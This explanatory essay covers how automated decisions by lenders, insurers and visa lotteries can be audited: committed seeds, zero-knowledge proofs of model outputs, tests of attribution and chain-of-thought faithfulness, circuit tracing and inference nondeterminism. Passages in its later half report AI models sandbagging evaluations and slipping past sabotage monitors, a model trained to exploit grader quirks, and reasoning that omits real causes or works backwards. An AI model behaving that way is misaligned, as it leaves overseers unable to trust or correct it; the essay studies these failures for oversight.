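A corrupt official could write down "tails" without tossing the coin, or could keep tossing until tails came up. If each toss has a 1 per cent chance of tails, 459 tosses would give him a 99 per cent chance of getting at least one, and a computer can do that in a moment. An overseer might catch him by counting, since 1,000 decisions should include about ten tails and 40 would be very suspicious. But Kroll and colleagues describe how the official could toss all the coins in advance, then arrange the cases so that the tails fall on people he dislikes. The total would still be what the overseer expects.

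This is a bigger problem for language models. The softmax function gives every word a probability above zero, so the model could write any text if the software samples from the whole vocabulary. Many systems cut off the least likely words, which rules some texts out. The insurer's model writes that a claim looks "fraudulent" one time in ten. An employee who wanted to reject the claim could rerun the model until it wrote that word, with a 90 per cent chance of getting it within 22 tries, and then save that result as a real output of the approved model.

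### Drawing a seed that nobody controls

The first part of the remedy is to have the program calculate all its random numbers from a recorded seed. Once the seed is fixed, the program has only one correct result, so an operator can cheat only by influencing the seed.

Any single source of seeds can be suspect. Someone can weight dice, or put certain ping-pong balls in a freezer and feel for the cold ones. The American standards agency NIST publishes new random numbers every few minutes, but some people distrust them because an intelligence agency had very likely exploited a secret weakness in another NIST standard. An employee of the association behind several American state lotteries received a ten-year sentence after he installed software on the computer that drew the numbers. Combining numbers from several parties who don't trust each other is therefore safer, because the result is unpredictable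 as long as one of them chooses at random.

Kroll and colleagues apply this to the US diversity visa lottery, which offers 50,000 visas a year. The State Department puts the applicants from each region in a random order and takes the required number from the top. Some applicants suspect the department of favouring certain people. In the 2012 lottery, programming errors and lax management led it to announce incorrect results. Its software appears to take random numbers from the computer's operating system, so nobody can rerun the draw and get the same order. Publishing the list of applicants would violate their privacy, and winners may face reprisals from people who think they won by secretly helping the United States.

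Here is a small version of the remedy, with a seed between 0 and 9:

1. The department chooses 7 and publishes a commitment to it. It also publishes commitments to its software and to the list of applicants in a fixed order.
2. At a public ceremony, someone draws a ball numbered 5.
3. The department opens its commitment and reveals the 7.
4. Everyone adds the two numbers and keeps the last digit. As 7 + 5 is 12, the seed is 2.

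The department couldn't steer the result, because it had sealed its 7 before the draw and each ball was equally likely. The person drawing the ball couldn't steer it either, even by cheating, because they didn't know what number the department had sealed. If the department had announced the 7, a dishonest person who wanted a seed of 2 would have known to draw a 5. If the department hadn't sealed a number, it could have waited for the 5 and then claimed to have chosen whatever number suited it. Rerunning the software wouldn't change the result, because a seed of 2 always gives the same winners.

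Suppose there are four applicants and two visas, and the software uses the toy rule "multiply by 5, add 3, and keep the remainder after dividing by 16". It gives each applicant the next number in the sequence, and the two lowest numbers win (in bold):

| Applicant | Number if the seed is 2 | Number if the seed is 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 13 | **2** |
| Bao | **4** | 13 |
| Carla | 7 | **4** |
| Dev | **6** | 7 |

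The department must seal the order of the list before the draw. Otherwise, once it knew the seed was 2, it could move Ana into second place and give her the winning 4. The real lottery would also need a far longer seed, because ten seeds can't produce all 24 possible orders of four people.

With a zero-knowledge proof, the department could show that the sealed software, sealed list and seed produced the announced winners, without publishing any names. An oversight body would still have to check that the software followed the law.

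The department could still cheat. It knows the seed as soon as it sees the 5, so if it dislikes the winners, it could claim to have lost its opening key and ask for another draw. The rules would have to treat this as misconduct. The department could also add invented applicants to the list and give any visas they won to its friends. Kroll and colleagues admit that this is harder to prevent, although research on secure electronic voting offers some methods.

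### The same scheme for a language model

The insurer could use the same approach. Before handling any claims, it would commit to the model's weights, its sampling rule and temperature, and a secret random number. When a claim arrived, the insurer would log a commitment to its text. The claimant would then supply another random number, and the software would combine both random numbers with the claim's reference number to make a seed. Finally, the insurer would prove that the output it sent came from running the committed model on that text with that seed.

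Suppose the seed produces the number 0.95 for the word after "This claim looks". The sampling rule might be to write "genuine" if the number is below 0.6, "incomplete" if it is between 0.6 and 0.9, and "fraudulent" if it is higher. The only correct output is therefore "fraudulent". If the number were 0.42, "fraudulent" would be provably wrong, even though the model gives it a probability of one in ten.

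The employee could no longer get a different answer by rerunning the same prompt, but he might still get one by adding a comma or entering the claim under a new reference number. So the log would have to include every run, not just the one the insurer relied on.

Computers can also round numbers slightly differently, which may change the result if a number is very close to 0.9. *FlashProve-Next* (2026), a proof system for language models, deals with this by defining its sampling rule entirely in whole-number arithmetic, and *Sable* (2026), another such system, fixes how the computer must round at every step. *DiFR* (2025) instead allows for small differences when checking outputs. This carries some risk, because someone who tampers with a model can make otherwise harmless rounding differences lead to different outputs, according to research cited in *FlashProve-Next*.

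A valid proof shows that a particular model and random draw produced a particular output. It doesn't show why the model gave "fraudulent" a probability of one in ten, or whether an insurer should use a language model to judge claims. *FlashProve-Next* excludes models with hidden backdoors from its guarantees, and Wang excludes poisoned training data. Kroll and colleagues state that a procedure isn't good just because it is followed consistently.

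Proofs can cover some questions about a decision's substance as well as its procedure. A lender could run its model twice, once with the applicant's sex reversed, and prove that both runs gave the same score. This would help an applicant who isn't allowed to see the model. But it wouldn't rule out discrimination through facts related to sex, such as having a job that mostly women do.

### What a proof costs

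Accounts of how much computation a proof requires vary enormously, partly because people measure it differently. *DiFR* calls zero-knowledge proofs impractical for language models. It reports that zkLLM, a system from 2024, took 803 seconds to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion weights, and cites an estimate that proving a 2,000-token answer would take about 18 days.

That estimate looks about 2,000 times too high. It assumes that each token needs its own 803-second proof, but a finished text can go through the model in a single pass that calculates the probabilities at every position. *Sable* puts zkLLM's proving time at 30.2 trillionths of a second per weight per token. At that rate, 803 seconds is enough for about 2,000 tokens, so one proof of about 13 minutes should cover the whole answer.

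*Sable* takes 0.48 to 0.75 trillionths of a second per weight per token on a model with about 32 billion weights, or 15 to 24 seconds for 1,000 tokens. Part of the improvement comes from a faster graphics processor. *Sable* also doesn't yet offer zero knowledge, whereas zkLLM hides the weights. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) compares published systems and finds proving times of about 0.02 to 0.9 seconds per token and checking times from milliseconds to seconds.

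Proving an output is still much slower than producing it. It took between 24 and about 1,000 times as long in the two systems in that comparison that report a baseline. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) tested three versions of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on ordinary processors. Proving a run on just 16 tokens took about 104 seconds for the smallest version and 526 seconds for the largest. From tests on smaller networks, Wang projects that a proof for the smallest GPT-2 would take about 14 minutes, or 2 minutes with 12 graphics processors. He recommends such proofs for medical and legal decisions and for later audits, where people can wait.

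Checking only part of the computation takes less work. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) proves a random selection of layers and reports a single trial on a model with 70 billion weights. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) does without full proofs. The provider commits to every number the network computed. The verifier picks an output neuron at random and recalculates it from the neurons that feed into it. It then does the same for one of those neurons, and so on back to the input. To pass, a provider that used a different model would have to invent numbers that fit the right weights along whichever path the verifier chose.

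This takes the provider milliseconds instead of minutes. But it reveals some information about the model, and its basic guarantee covers only detecting models whose behaviour differs substantially from the right one's. Anchuri and colleagues tried to fool it in several other ways and failed, which is encouraging but doesn't prove that nobody can.

Spot checks are better at catching widespread cheating than a single instance. Suppose an auditor checks 1 per cent of claims at random, and every check detects any cheating. An insurer that used a cheaper model on 500 claims would have a 99.3 per cent chance of being caught. If it did so for only one claim, the chance would be 1 per cent, so a person with a complaint needs their own case checked.

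An insurer that made its commitments at the time of the decision can wait to produce a proof until somebody complains, which takes much less work than checking every case. Often it won't need a zero-knowledge proof even then. As Kroll and colleagues note, a court can order the operator to reveal the sealed policy and input, and check that they match the commitments. An expert could then rerun the case. Zero-knowledge proofs are mainly useful to people who aren't allowed to see the model or the data, such as customers and the public. The work needed to produce proofs is therefore a poor excuse for failing to make commitments, which take little work but must be made before any dispute.

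Proofs about how a developer trained a model are at an earlier stage. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports times of 16 to 131 seconds for models with 125 million to 13 billion weights, but each figure covers one challenge of 512 tokens, and training a language model involves billions of tokens or more.

### When the complaint is false

Kroll's 2015 doctoral thesis sets out a detailed protocol for accountable decisions. An authority commits to its secret policy, and each person sends in their data. The authority returns a result and posts a zero-knowledge proof in a public log. Kroll informally analysed whether people could hold the authority to account, but not whether the authority could defend itself.

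Künnemann, Esiyok and Backes (2018) use a stricter definition in *Automated Verification of Accountability in Security Protocols*. A protocol provides accountability only if it always identifies the parties whose misbehaviour caused a violation, and blames nobody when there was no violation. Kroll's protocol fails this test because anyone subject to a decision could falsely accuse the authority of cheating, as Künnemann and two co-authors had found in earlier work.

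Suppose our applicant reports one missed payment and the lender refuses him. The lender seals his form and posts a valid proof. The applicant then insists that he reported no missed payments. The proof shows that the lender calculated the score correctly from the form it sealed, but not that he sent that form, so it cannot resolve their dispute over what he reported.

Künnemann and colleagues fix this by having the person sign a commitment to the data before the authority processes it, and having the authority sign the result it returns. In another version, the person chooses the data commitment that appears in the authority's proof. They used software to check both versions against every way of cheating possible in their mathematical model of the protocol. The checks took about 97 and 34 minutes and found no remaining flaws.

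To make the analysis possible, Künnemann and colleagues left out the part of the protocol that handles random choices, so their results don't cover a visa lottery or a language model that samples its words. Whoever judges a dispute also needs an independent way to check whether the result was correct, because a dishonest party may have made the log useless. A court could perhaps do this by ordering the authority to disclose its policy, but a journalist couldn't. A dishonest authority can also stall by posting an invalid proof.

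The false accusations matter to honest applicants as well. If anyone could fake a complaint, a lender could dismiss the real ones as fakes.

### Records that a proof cannot replace

Public logs already work on a large scale for websites. In Certificate Transparency, organisations log the digital certificates that websites use to prove their identity. Auditors check that nobody has tampered with the logs, and a website's owner can search them for a certificate issued without permission. Künnemann and colleagues verified a simplified model of this system too. The system works because the owner knows which certificates are legitimate. A loan applicant looking at a log of sealed decisions would have that knowledge only about his own case.

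A commitment can show that a record hasn't changed, but not that the operator recorded the right things. Programs log only the events someone has programmed them to log. In *Outlining Traceability* (2021), Kroll argues that an overseer needs to know how and why people built a system as well as what it did. He calls this traceability. For our lender, traceability would mean connecting the refusal to the version of the model, the tests that version passed, the person who approved it and the reasons for the 0.30 threshold.

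The reviewability framework of Cobbe and colleagues is similar but starts from administrative law, in which courts review how officials reach decisions. It divides automated decision-making into technical and organisational steps to work out what records a reviewer would need from each. For the choice of threshold, a dated half-page memo giving the lender's reasons might be enough, and the lender could commit to the memo along with the weights.

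Suppose the lender does all of this and tells our applicant by letter that it refused him because of a missed payment. He can verify that the approved model calculated 0.37 from the form he signed. But the stated reason is a separate claim about what caused the score, and it could be false even if every commitment and proof is valid.

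## Experiments that test explanations of single outputs

The letter gives a missed payment as the reason. A program probably estimated how much each fact about the applicant added to his score, and an employee put the fact that added the most in the letter. Nobody at the lender found the reason by reading the network. An explanation is faithful if it states what caused the output, whether or not it sounds plausible. The applicant can't tell from the wording whether his explanation is faithful, and the employee probably can't either.

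Testing an explanation requires changing the model or its input and checking whether the result matches what the explanation implies. Researchers have tested estimates like the lender's this way, as well as the reasoning that language models write out before they answer and diagrams of the steps inside a model.

### Dividing a score among its causes

Programs like the lender's use feature attribution, which gives each input a number for its share of the output. A popular method called SHAP takes its rule from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley devised it for dividing winnings among players who cooperate. Suppose only two facts affect the score:

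| Missed payment | Recent move | Score |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0.10 |
| Yes | No | 0.20 |
| No | Yes | 0.15 |
| Yes | Yes | 0.37 |

Our applicant has both. SHAP compares him with a baseline, in this case a person with neither, and adds the facts one at a time. If it adds the missed payment first, the score rises by 0.10, and the move then adds 0.17. In the other order, the move adds 0.05 and the missed payment adds 0.22. SHAP averages the two orders, which gives 0.16 to the missed payment and 0.11 to the move. Together they make 0.27, the whole difference between his score and the baseline. (Real software usually takes the average over the training data as its baseline, and tries only a sample of the combinations when there are many features.)

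So the letter has some basis. But the applicant would naturally subtract 0.16 from 0.37 and conclude that he would have scored 0.21 without the missed payment, when he would have scored 0.15. He also wouldn't learn that he would have got the loan despite the missed payment if he hadn't moved.

Two methods can also divide the same score differently. Suppose part of a model's score is 0.12 × *d* × *c*², where *d* measures an applicant's debts and *c* his recent applications for credit, both scaled so that he has 1 and the baseline person has 0. This part adds 0.12 to his score. SHAP gives 0.06 to each feature, because neither adds anything without the other. Integrated Gradients moves in a straight line from the baseline person to the applicant and adds up each feature's effect along the way. It gives 0.04 to the debts and 0.08 to the credit applications, because *c* is squared. Both calculations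 are arithmetically correct. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) mentions a published example of such a disagreement by Mukund Sundararajan and Amir Najmi, who pointed out that it isn't clear which method is correct.

### Scrambling the model

For image classifiers, attribution produces a saliency map, a picture that highlights the pixels that mattered most. People often judged these maps by eye. If a network recognised a bird and the map highlighted the bird, the method seemed to work.

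Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, devised two tests that don't depend on how a map looks. In the first, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting from the output. A network with random weights can't recognise a bird, so a map that explained the trained network should change. In the second, they shuffled the labels in the training data and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95 per cent of them. This network did no better than chance on new images. If, for example, shuffling the diagnoses in a set of CT scans left the maps unchanged, the maps couldn't explain how the scans relate to the diagnoses.

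Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM gave practically the same maps after the model's weights were randomized. Their maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that finds outlines without any training. The plain gradient (how fast the output changes with each pixel) and GradCAM passed both tests. Integrated Gradients was in between. Its maps still showed the shape of the bird after several blocks of layers had random weights, but which pixels counted for the answer and which counted against it soon bore no relation to the original map. An analyst who looked only at the shape could have mistaken such a map for a real explanation.

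*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, a 2021 reply, found that the results depend on the task. It used images with more than one object, only one of which determined the label. On those images, Guided Backpropagation highlighted the right object and passed the modified test. So a method's failure in the 2018 tests doesn't prove that it is useless on every task. But passing is weak evidence too, because it shows only that a map depends on the model in some way, and nobody has a correct map to compare it with.

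### A proof about attributions

SHAP and Integrated Gradients have two mathematical properties that made them look reliable. They are complete, meaning that the attributions add up to the difference between the score and the average score in the baseline. They are also linear, which here means that if a model adds up a separate function of each feature, a feature's attribution depends only on its own function. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that any method with both properties can be no better than guessing for predicting what would happen if a fact about the applicant changed.

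A model with a single feature shows why. Suppose the score depends only on the share of income that someone spends on debt repayments. Our applicant spends 40 per cent and scores 0.37, while the average applicant scores 0.25. Completeness forces the attribution to be 0.37 − 0.25 = 0.12, whatever the model does near 40 per cent. In model A, each extra percentage point adds 0.01 to the score, and in model B it subtracts 0.01:

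| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Score at 40 per cent | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Average score of all applicants | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Attribution to debt | +0.12 | +0.12 |
| Score at 32 per cent | 0.29 | 0.45 |

A lender could truthfully report an attribution of +0.12 in both cases. If the applicant then paid off some debt, model A would approve him and model B would rate him worse than before.

The theorem extends this to many features. For any two ways a model might respond to small changes in a feature, there are two models, one responding in each way, that have exactly the same attribution. So if a rule for reading attributions is guaranteed to detect the first kind of response with probability *q*, its guaranteed probability of detecting the second is at most 1 − *q*. Guessing with a suitably biased coin, without looking at the model, would do equally well.

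The proof requires that features vary continuously (or take more than a few values) and that the baseline include cases some distance from the applicant. It also requires a type of model flexible enough to behave differently far from him while staying the same near him. Neural networks of reasonable size are that flexible, but a simple scoring formula isn't, because changing its slope in one place changes it everywhere. For such formulas, most attribution methods do identify what the model is doing.

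The theorem is also about the worst case, and attributions might be more reliable for the networks people train in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this with ten networks for each of eight datasets, including one about credit approval. They used the attributions to predict whether raising a feature would raise or lower the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Methods based on the slope near the input being explained sometimes did much better on tabular data, but on images every method was about as good as random guessing.

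These results concern one use of attributions, the one that matters most to a refused applicant. Attributions can still help a researcher who wants ideas to test, as they helped the mathematicians studying knots.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model on changed inputs until the answer is clear. Suppose the output can never change faster than the input, and an engineer wants to know whether changing a feature by up to 5 per cent can move the output by more than 1 per cent. For a single feature, their formula gives a 92 per cent chance of detecting such a change with five runs. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that may change together, reaching about 20,000 for ten features. A computer can run a small credit model that many times quickly, but the method is impractical for images with thousands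 of pixels.

### Using a model that people can read

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that organisations making high-stakes decisions should use interpretable models instead of trying to explain black boxes. She reasons that an explanation simpler than the model must be wrong about some cases, because if it were right about all of them, the organisation could use it in place of the model.

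A lender that used a simple scoring formula, with a fixed number of points for each missed payment, could explain an applicant's score by showing him the sum. The explanation would be faithful because it would be the same calculation that produced the score. People can also spot bad rules in such a formula before anyone gets hurt. If the hospital's pneumonia model had been a table of points, a doctor who saw that it subtracted points for asthma would have asked why, and the hospital could have discovered the problem that way.

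Rudin thinks readable models are often as accurate as opaque ones when the inputs are meaningful facts, such as age or payment history, despite the usual objection that they make more mistakes. Predictive multiplicity gives some reason to agree with her, because when many models tie for the best accuracy, a simple one may well be among them. The lender can test this in its own case by training both kinds and comparing them on the same past applicants. If the simple model is equally accurate, the lender will struggle to justify the opaque one. If the opaque model would wrongly refuse 50 fewer creditworthy people in every 1,000, giving it up would harm those people, and the lender would have to justify that too.

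Rudin's proposal helps the insurer less, because nobody knows how to write a points table for interpreting a letter about a burst pipe. The insurer could use a language model to extract facts such as the date of the leak and the cost of repairs, then apply written rules to those facts. The extraction would still be opaque, but an employee could check the date against the letter.

### Reasoning that a model writes down

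A language model can also write out reasons for its answer in ordinary words. Researchers call the reasoning that a model writes before its answer a chain of thought. This text becomes part of the context, so it affects the answer. But the claim also stays in the context, so it can influence the answer in ways that don't appear in the written reasoning.

Researchers can measure how much a model's written reasoning affects its answer by altering that reasoning. *Lie to Me* (2026), a study of reasoning models, describes earlier experiments in which researchers cut Claude models' reasoning short, inserted mistakes into it or paraphrased it. If the model gives the same answer after researchers delete half of its reasoning, that half can't have mattered much. If an inserted mistake carries through to the answer, the model was relying on that step.

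Tampering can't reveal a cause that the text leaves out. For this, researchers plant a cause themselves:

1. They ask a multiple-choice question and record the answer.
2. They ask it again with a hint that points to a different option, such as a remark that an expert prefers C.
3. They keep the cases in which the answer switched to C.
4. They count how often the reasoning in those cases mentions the hint.

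Researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, used this design on reasoning models in 2025 and found that the models' explanations often left out the hint.

The percentage of switched answers whose reasoning mentions the hint should be corrected for switches that would have happened anyway, because a model can't fairly be faulted for leaving out a hint that made no difference. Suppose 200 answers in 1,000 switch to option C when a hint is added, and the reasoning mentions the hint in 120 of those cases. The uncorrected rate is 60 per cent. If 30 answers would have switched to C without the hint because of random sampling, the hint caused only about 170 of the switches, and the rate is closer to 71 per cent.

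Planted hints are also artificial, and a model might mention real influences more or less often than it mentions hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) uses no hints and looks for signs such as a model giving the same answer to two questions that contradict each other. Suppose an insurer asks a model whether the first of two claims is larger, then whether the second is larger, and gets "yes" both times, with a different argument each time. At least one argument is wrong, and the pattern suggests that something other than the arguments produced the "yes". Models trained to reason at length did better than others on such tests but were still not entirely faithful. *Lie to Me* cites a hint study of three reasoning models that also found them substantially more faithful than their ordinary counterparts, though that study used only one kind of hint and one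 set of questions.

Researchers call a model's reasoning monitorable if reading it would reveal a problem. An overseer may care more about this than about whether the reasoning is a true account. *Lie to Me* explains that the two can differ, because every statement in a chain of thought may be accurate while the factor that matters most is missing. For example, an insurer's model might correctly describe the date, the damage and the policy terms but never mention that the claimant's surname changed the result.

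By this measure, newer models are not necessarily easier to check. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), released with GPT-6 Astra in September, reports that Astra is harder to monitor than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra is better at controlling what appears in its chain of thought and less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers instructed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes got past the company's monitors during sabotage tasks. According to The Stack, the model card, a technical document OpenAI published with the model, calls the change a "substantial decrease".

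OpenAI says these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade its monitors. It found no sign that the model hides reasoning inside ordinary-looking text, and says Astra breaks safety restrictions less often than Sol did. This may all be true, and a company has little reason to exaggerate a weakness in its own product. But an error rate measured on Sol's reasoning evidently doesn't apply to Astra's, so an overseer needs new measurements for every model.

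The design of future models could make this harder. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses looped transformers, which pass their internal numbers through the same layers several times so that the model can do more computation without writing anything down. Several safety experts told Fortune they worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent, since other companies might take the technique further until nobody could read a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work on governance at OpenAI, urged the company to lead work on an industry-wide standard.

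### Tracing the steps inside a model

If the written reasoning may leave out a cause, an investigator could look for it in the network. Individual neurons are hard to interpret because each one takes part in representing several features. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, get around this by training a second network to imitate parts of the first. The method works as follows:

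1. They train the imitation to reproduce the output of the original's neurons in each layer, using millions of new units called features. A penalty for using many features at once keeps most of them inactive on any given text.
2. They label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it. One might respond to mentions of Texas, for example.
3. For a particular prompt, they calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the next word. They add a correction wherever the imitation differs from the original.
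4. They remove the weaker links and group similar features, which leaves a diagram small enough to read.
5. They return to the original model, suppress or boost some of the features, and see whether the output changes as the diagram predicts.

The last step is essential because the corrections in step 3 make the imitation's output exactly match the original's on that prompt, but the imitation may compute it differently.

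Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024. They gave it the text "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it correctly continued with "Austin". The diagram showed that the model both worked out the answer in steps and used a memorised link. "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, which combined with "capital" features to produce "Austin", and a direct link also ran from Dallas to Austin.

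To test this, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "Dallas" features in the original model, and it named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features that prepare the model to name a capital, it continued with something that wasn't a capital. They then replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features found with a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model used Texas as an intermediate step, because a memorised link from Dallas to Austin would not have produced the capital of California.

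The method can also show when a written explanation is false. In one case, the model wrote what looked like a calculation, but Lindsey and colleagues found that it had worked backwards from a target answer to an intermediate result that would lead to it.

A medical example is closer to the decisions that overseers care about. Lindsey and colleagues asked the model which other symptom a doctor should check for in a woman who was 30 weeks pregnant and had high blood pressure, a headache and pain in her upper abdomen. The model suggested visual disturbances. The diagram showed features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, although the word wasn't in the prompt. When the researchers suppressed these features, the model instead suggested asking about decreased appetite, which fits a gallbladder problem, the other diagnosis in the diagram. But when they asked about a man with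 swollen ankles and shortness of breath, the model suggested asking about chest pain, and they couldn't tell from the diagram whether it had compared the possible diagnoses.

They estimate that the diagrams gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even then, the diagrams captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing, and the published cases are successes that they selected. The method also doesn't explain why the model moves information from one word to another, which for some prompts may be the most important part. The imitation is far from perfect when it runs without corrections. For a smaller research model, the best version predicted the same next word as the original on 50 per cent of test prompts. (Ameisen and colleagues left out the easy ones, so it would probably do better on ordinary text.)

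Finding one cause of an output doesn't rule out others. Lindsey and colleagues also studied a model that researchers had trained to have a hidden aim of exploiting known quirks in the system that graded its answers. One quirk was that the system gave higher scores to answers that told people to call the emergency services whenever a conversation touched on law. After listing some top law schools, the model gave this advice in 42 per cent of 50 sampled continuations. When the researchers suppressed features linked to the quirks, the share fell to 6 per cent. The features were clearly a cause, but something else could still produce the advice. When outputs are sampled, this kind of explanation accounts for a change in the probability of an output, and whether that output appears in a given sample still depends partly on chance.

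### Reading words that the model doesn't write

In July 2026, Anthropic's researchers published a different method, the Jacobian lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. For each layer, they calculate how a small change in the layer's numbers would affect the words the model writes at that point or later, and average this over 1,000 prompts. Applying the average to the numbers from a new prompt gives a ranked list of words the model is in a position to write, even if it never writes them.

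Given the text "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model answers "8". The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but it appears in the lens. When the researchers replaced the "spider" component with the one for "ant", the answer changed to "6". They repeated this with 50 two-step questions, and the answer changed as predicted in 54 per cent of cases on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. With so few questions, a 70 per cent result is compatible with a true rate between about 56 and 81 per cent.

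This result is more useful to an overseer than a collection of successful cases because it includes the failures. But the success rate depends heavily on the subject. In another test, the researchers swapped one country, month, animal or number for another in 16 kinds of question. Only 76 of 192 swaps gave the predicted answer. Doubling the strength of the change raised that to 101. Countries worked best and numbers worst.

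The paper also shows that seeing a word in the lens doesn't prove that it influenced the output. The researchers showed the model passages in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the lens. When they asked the model to name a famous author in the passage's language, the swap changed its answer from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo. When they asked it to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish, even though "Spanish" had been visible in the lens during that task too.

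The lens can also miss information that the model uses. When the model continued a text with lines of a fixed width, it broke each line in about the right place, so it must have kept track of the length. But numbers appeared in the lens only when the researchers asked a question that required the number of characters. An auditor who searched the lens for a claimant's nationality and found nothing therefore could not conclude that the model had ignored it.

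The researchers call the lens imperfect, partly because it finds only concepts that correspond to a single word or word fragment in the model's vocabulary. Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic, the company that makes the models. Anthropic has published *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a collection of responses it invited from outside experts, and Hugging Face's *J-Space* tries to reproduce a small example on an open model. An overseer would need more outside testing than this to use the lens against a company.

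### Checking a stated reason

The lender's explanation is the easiest to check, because an engineer only has to rerun the model without the missed payment. If the score falls below 0.30, the missed payment made the difference. This result has no error rate because it comes from the model itself. But she has to be careful about what she deletes, because if the missed payment also led to a late fee and a lower credit rating, removing only one of the three could make it look harmless. The test also shows only whether this fact mattered to this decision, not how the network combined it with everything else.

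Finding a cause that nobody has suggested is harder. An overseer might look for one in the model's written reasoning or use methods that look inside the model, and would need to know how often these miss a cause. Researchers can measure that rate only where they already know the cause, usually because they planted it, as with the hints and the model with a hidden aim. The rate may be different for another model, or for a cause that arose by accident in training.

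A method that misses a lot provides little reassurance when it finds nothing. Suppose one in ten rejected claims is rejected because of the claimant's nationality, and a method detects a quarter of these cases and never raises a false alarm. If it finds nothing in a rejected claim, the probability that nationality was the reason falls from 10 per cent to only 7.7 per cent. If the method detected nine in ten of these cases, the probability would fall to about 1 per cent. Lindsey and colleagues say of their own work that a failure to find a problem should only very modestly reduce the suspicion that a model is dangerous. The overseer has much stronger evidence when the method does find something and changing it in the original model changes the output.

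Even the simple test of deleting a fact can require the insurer to run the model many times. If the overseer cares only about the single word "fraudulent", the insurer can read its probability directly from the model with and without the claimant's surname. But to test the surname's effect on the whole assessment, the insurer has to sample many assessments with and without it and count how many accuse the claimant of fraud. Suppose the share falls from 10 per cent to 4 per cent when the surname is removed. The insurer would need about 280 runs with the surname and another 280 without it to have an 80 per cent chance of telling that difference from luck.

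## Experiments that run the same model many times

The insurer needs hundreds of runs because its software picks words at random, but a past run can still be repeatable. In 2018 Kroll argued that engineers can make any system fully reproducible, even one that needs randomness. He wrote that computers are deterministic machines, so any failure to reproduce an output comes from poor engineering. If the system ought to be reproducible, he considered the failure malpractice. He conceded in a footnote that reproducible systems are often hard to build.

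This is easy to test on a language model. Setting the temperature to zero removes the sampling, so a model that receives the same question 1,000 times should return the same text each time. Often it doesn't, and a common explanation for the variation is mostly wrong.

### How the same sum can give two results

Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each addition. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it works from left to right, 1,000 + 4 makes 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, the total is 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010.

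Real computers keep more digits but have the same problem. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, gives an example with eight numbers that should add up to exactly zero. Adding them in different orders produced 102 different totals, all close to zero.

A language model adds up thousands of products in every layer, and the order of addition can affect the result. The operations it normally uses to produce text fix that order in advance. Thinking Machines Lab multiplied the same two large tables of numbers on a graphics processor 1,000 times and got exactly the same result every time. The lab was testing the usual explanation for why outputs vary between runs, which was that the processor's parallel units may finish in a different order each time.

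The order changes because a server handles many customers' requests together, in a batch. When the batch is large, the software can give each parallel unit whole sums. When it is small, this would leave some units idle, so the software may split one sum among several units and combine their partial totals. In the three-digit example, the server might compute (1,000 + 4) + 4 for a claim that arrives on a busy afternoon, and 1,000 + (4 + 4) for the same claim at night. The server would repeat its calculation if exactly the same requests arrived together again, but the insurer doesn't control how many other people are using it.

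### Eighty answers to one request

To measure the effect, the company's engineers sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to a large open model, Qwen3-235B, at a temperature of zero. They got 80 different answers. The most common one appeared 78 times, so two runs picked at random would have matched less than 8 per cent of the time.

All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". Both are correct, since Queens is part of the city. But each choice became part of the context for everything after it, and the answers diverged again later.

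The engineers then rewrote the operations that add up numbers so that the order of addition stayed the same for any batch size. With this change, all 1,000 answers were identical.

The fix makes the software slower. In a speed test on a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the ordinary software, 55 seconds with the first version of the fix and 42 seconds with an improved one. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes building the same approach into SGLang, a widely used program for running language models. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) reports that a server can handle roughly a third fewer requests with the fix, a small slowdown compared with that of a zero-knowledge proof.

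So Kroll was right that a lack of reproducibility is a choice, but "poor engineering" seems too harsh. Letting the order of addition vary makes a service faster. That is a sensible trade for a recipe chatbot, but it is harder to defend for an insurer that may have to show a court how it assessed a claim.

The insurer may not be able to make this choice itself. Didenko and colleagues report that companies selling access to their models over the internet don't guarantee identical outputs. They quote a warning in Anthropic's documentation that identical inputs may produce different outputs even at a temperature of zero. An insurer that wanted exact replay could run an open model on its own computers, and an overseer could reasonably ask why it hadn't.

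### Which answers rounding can change

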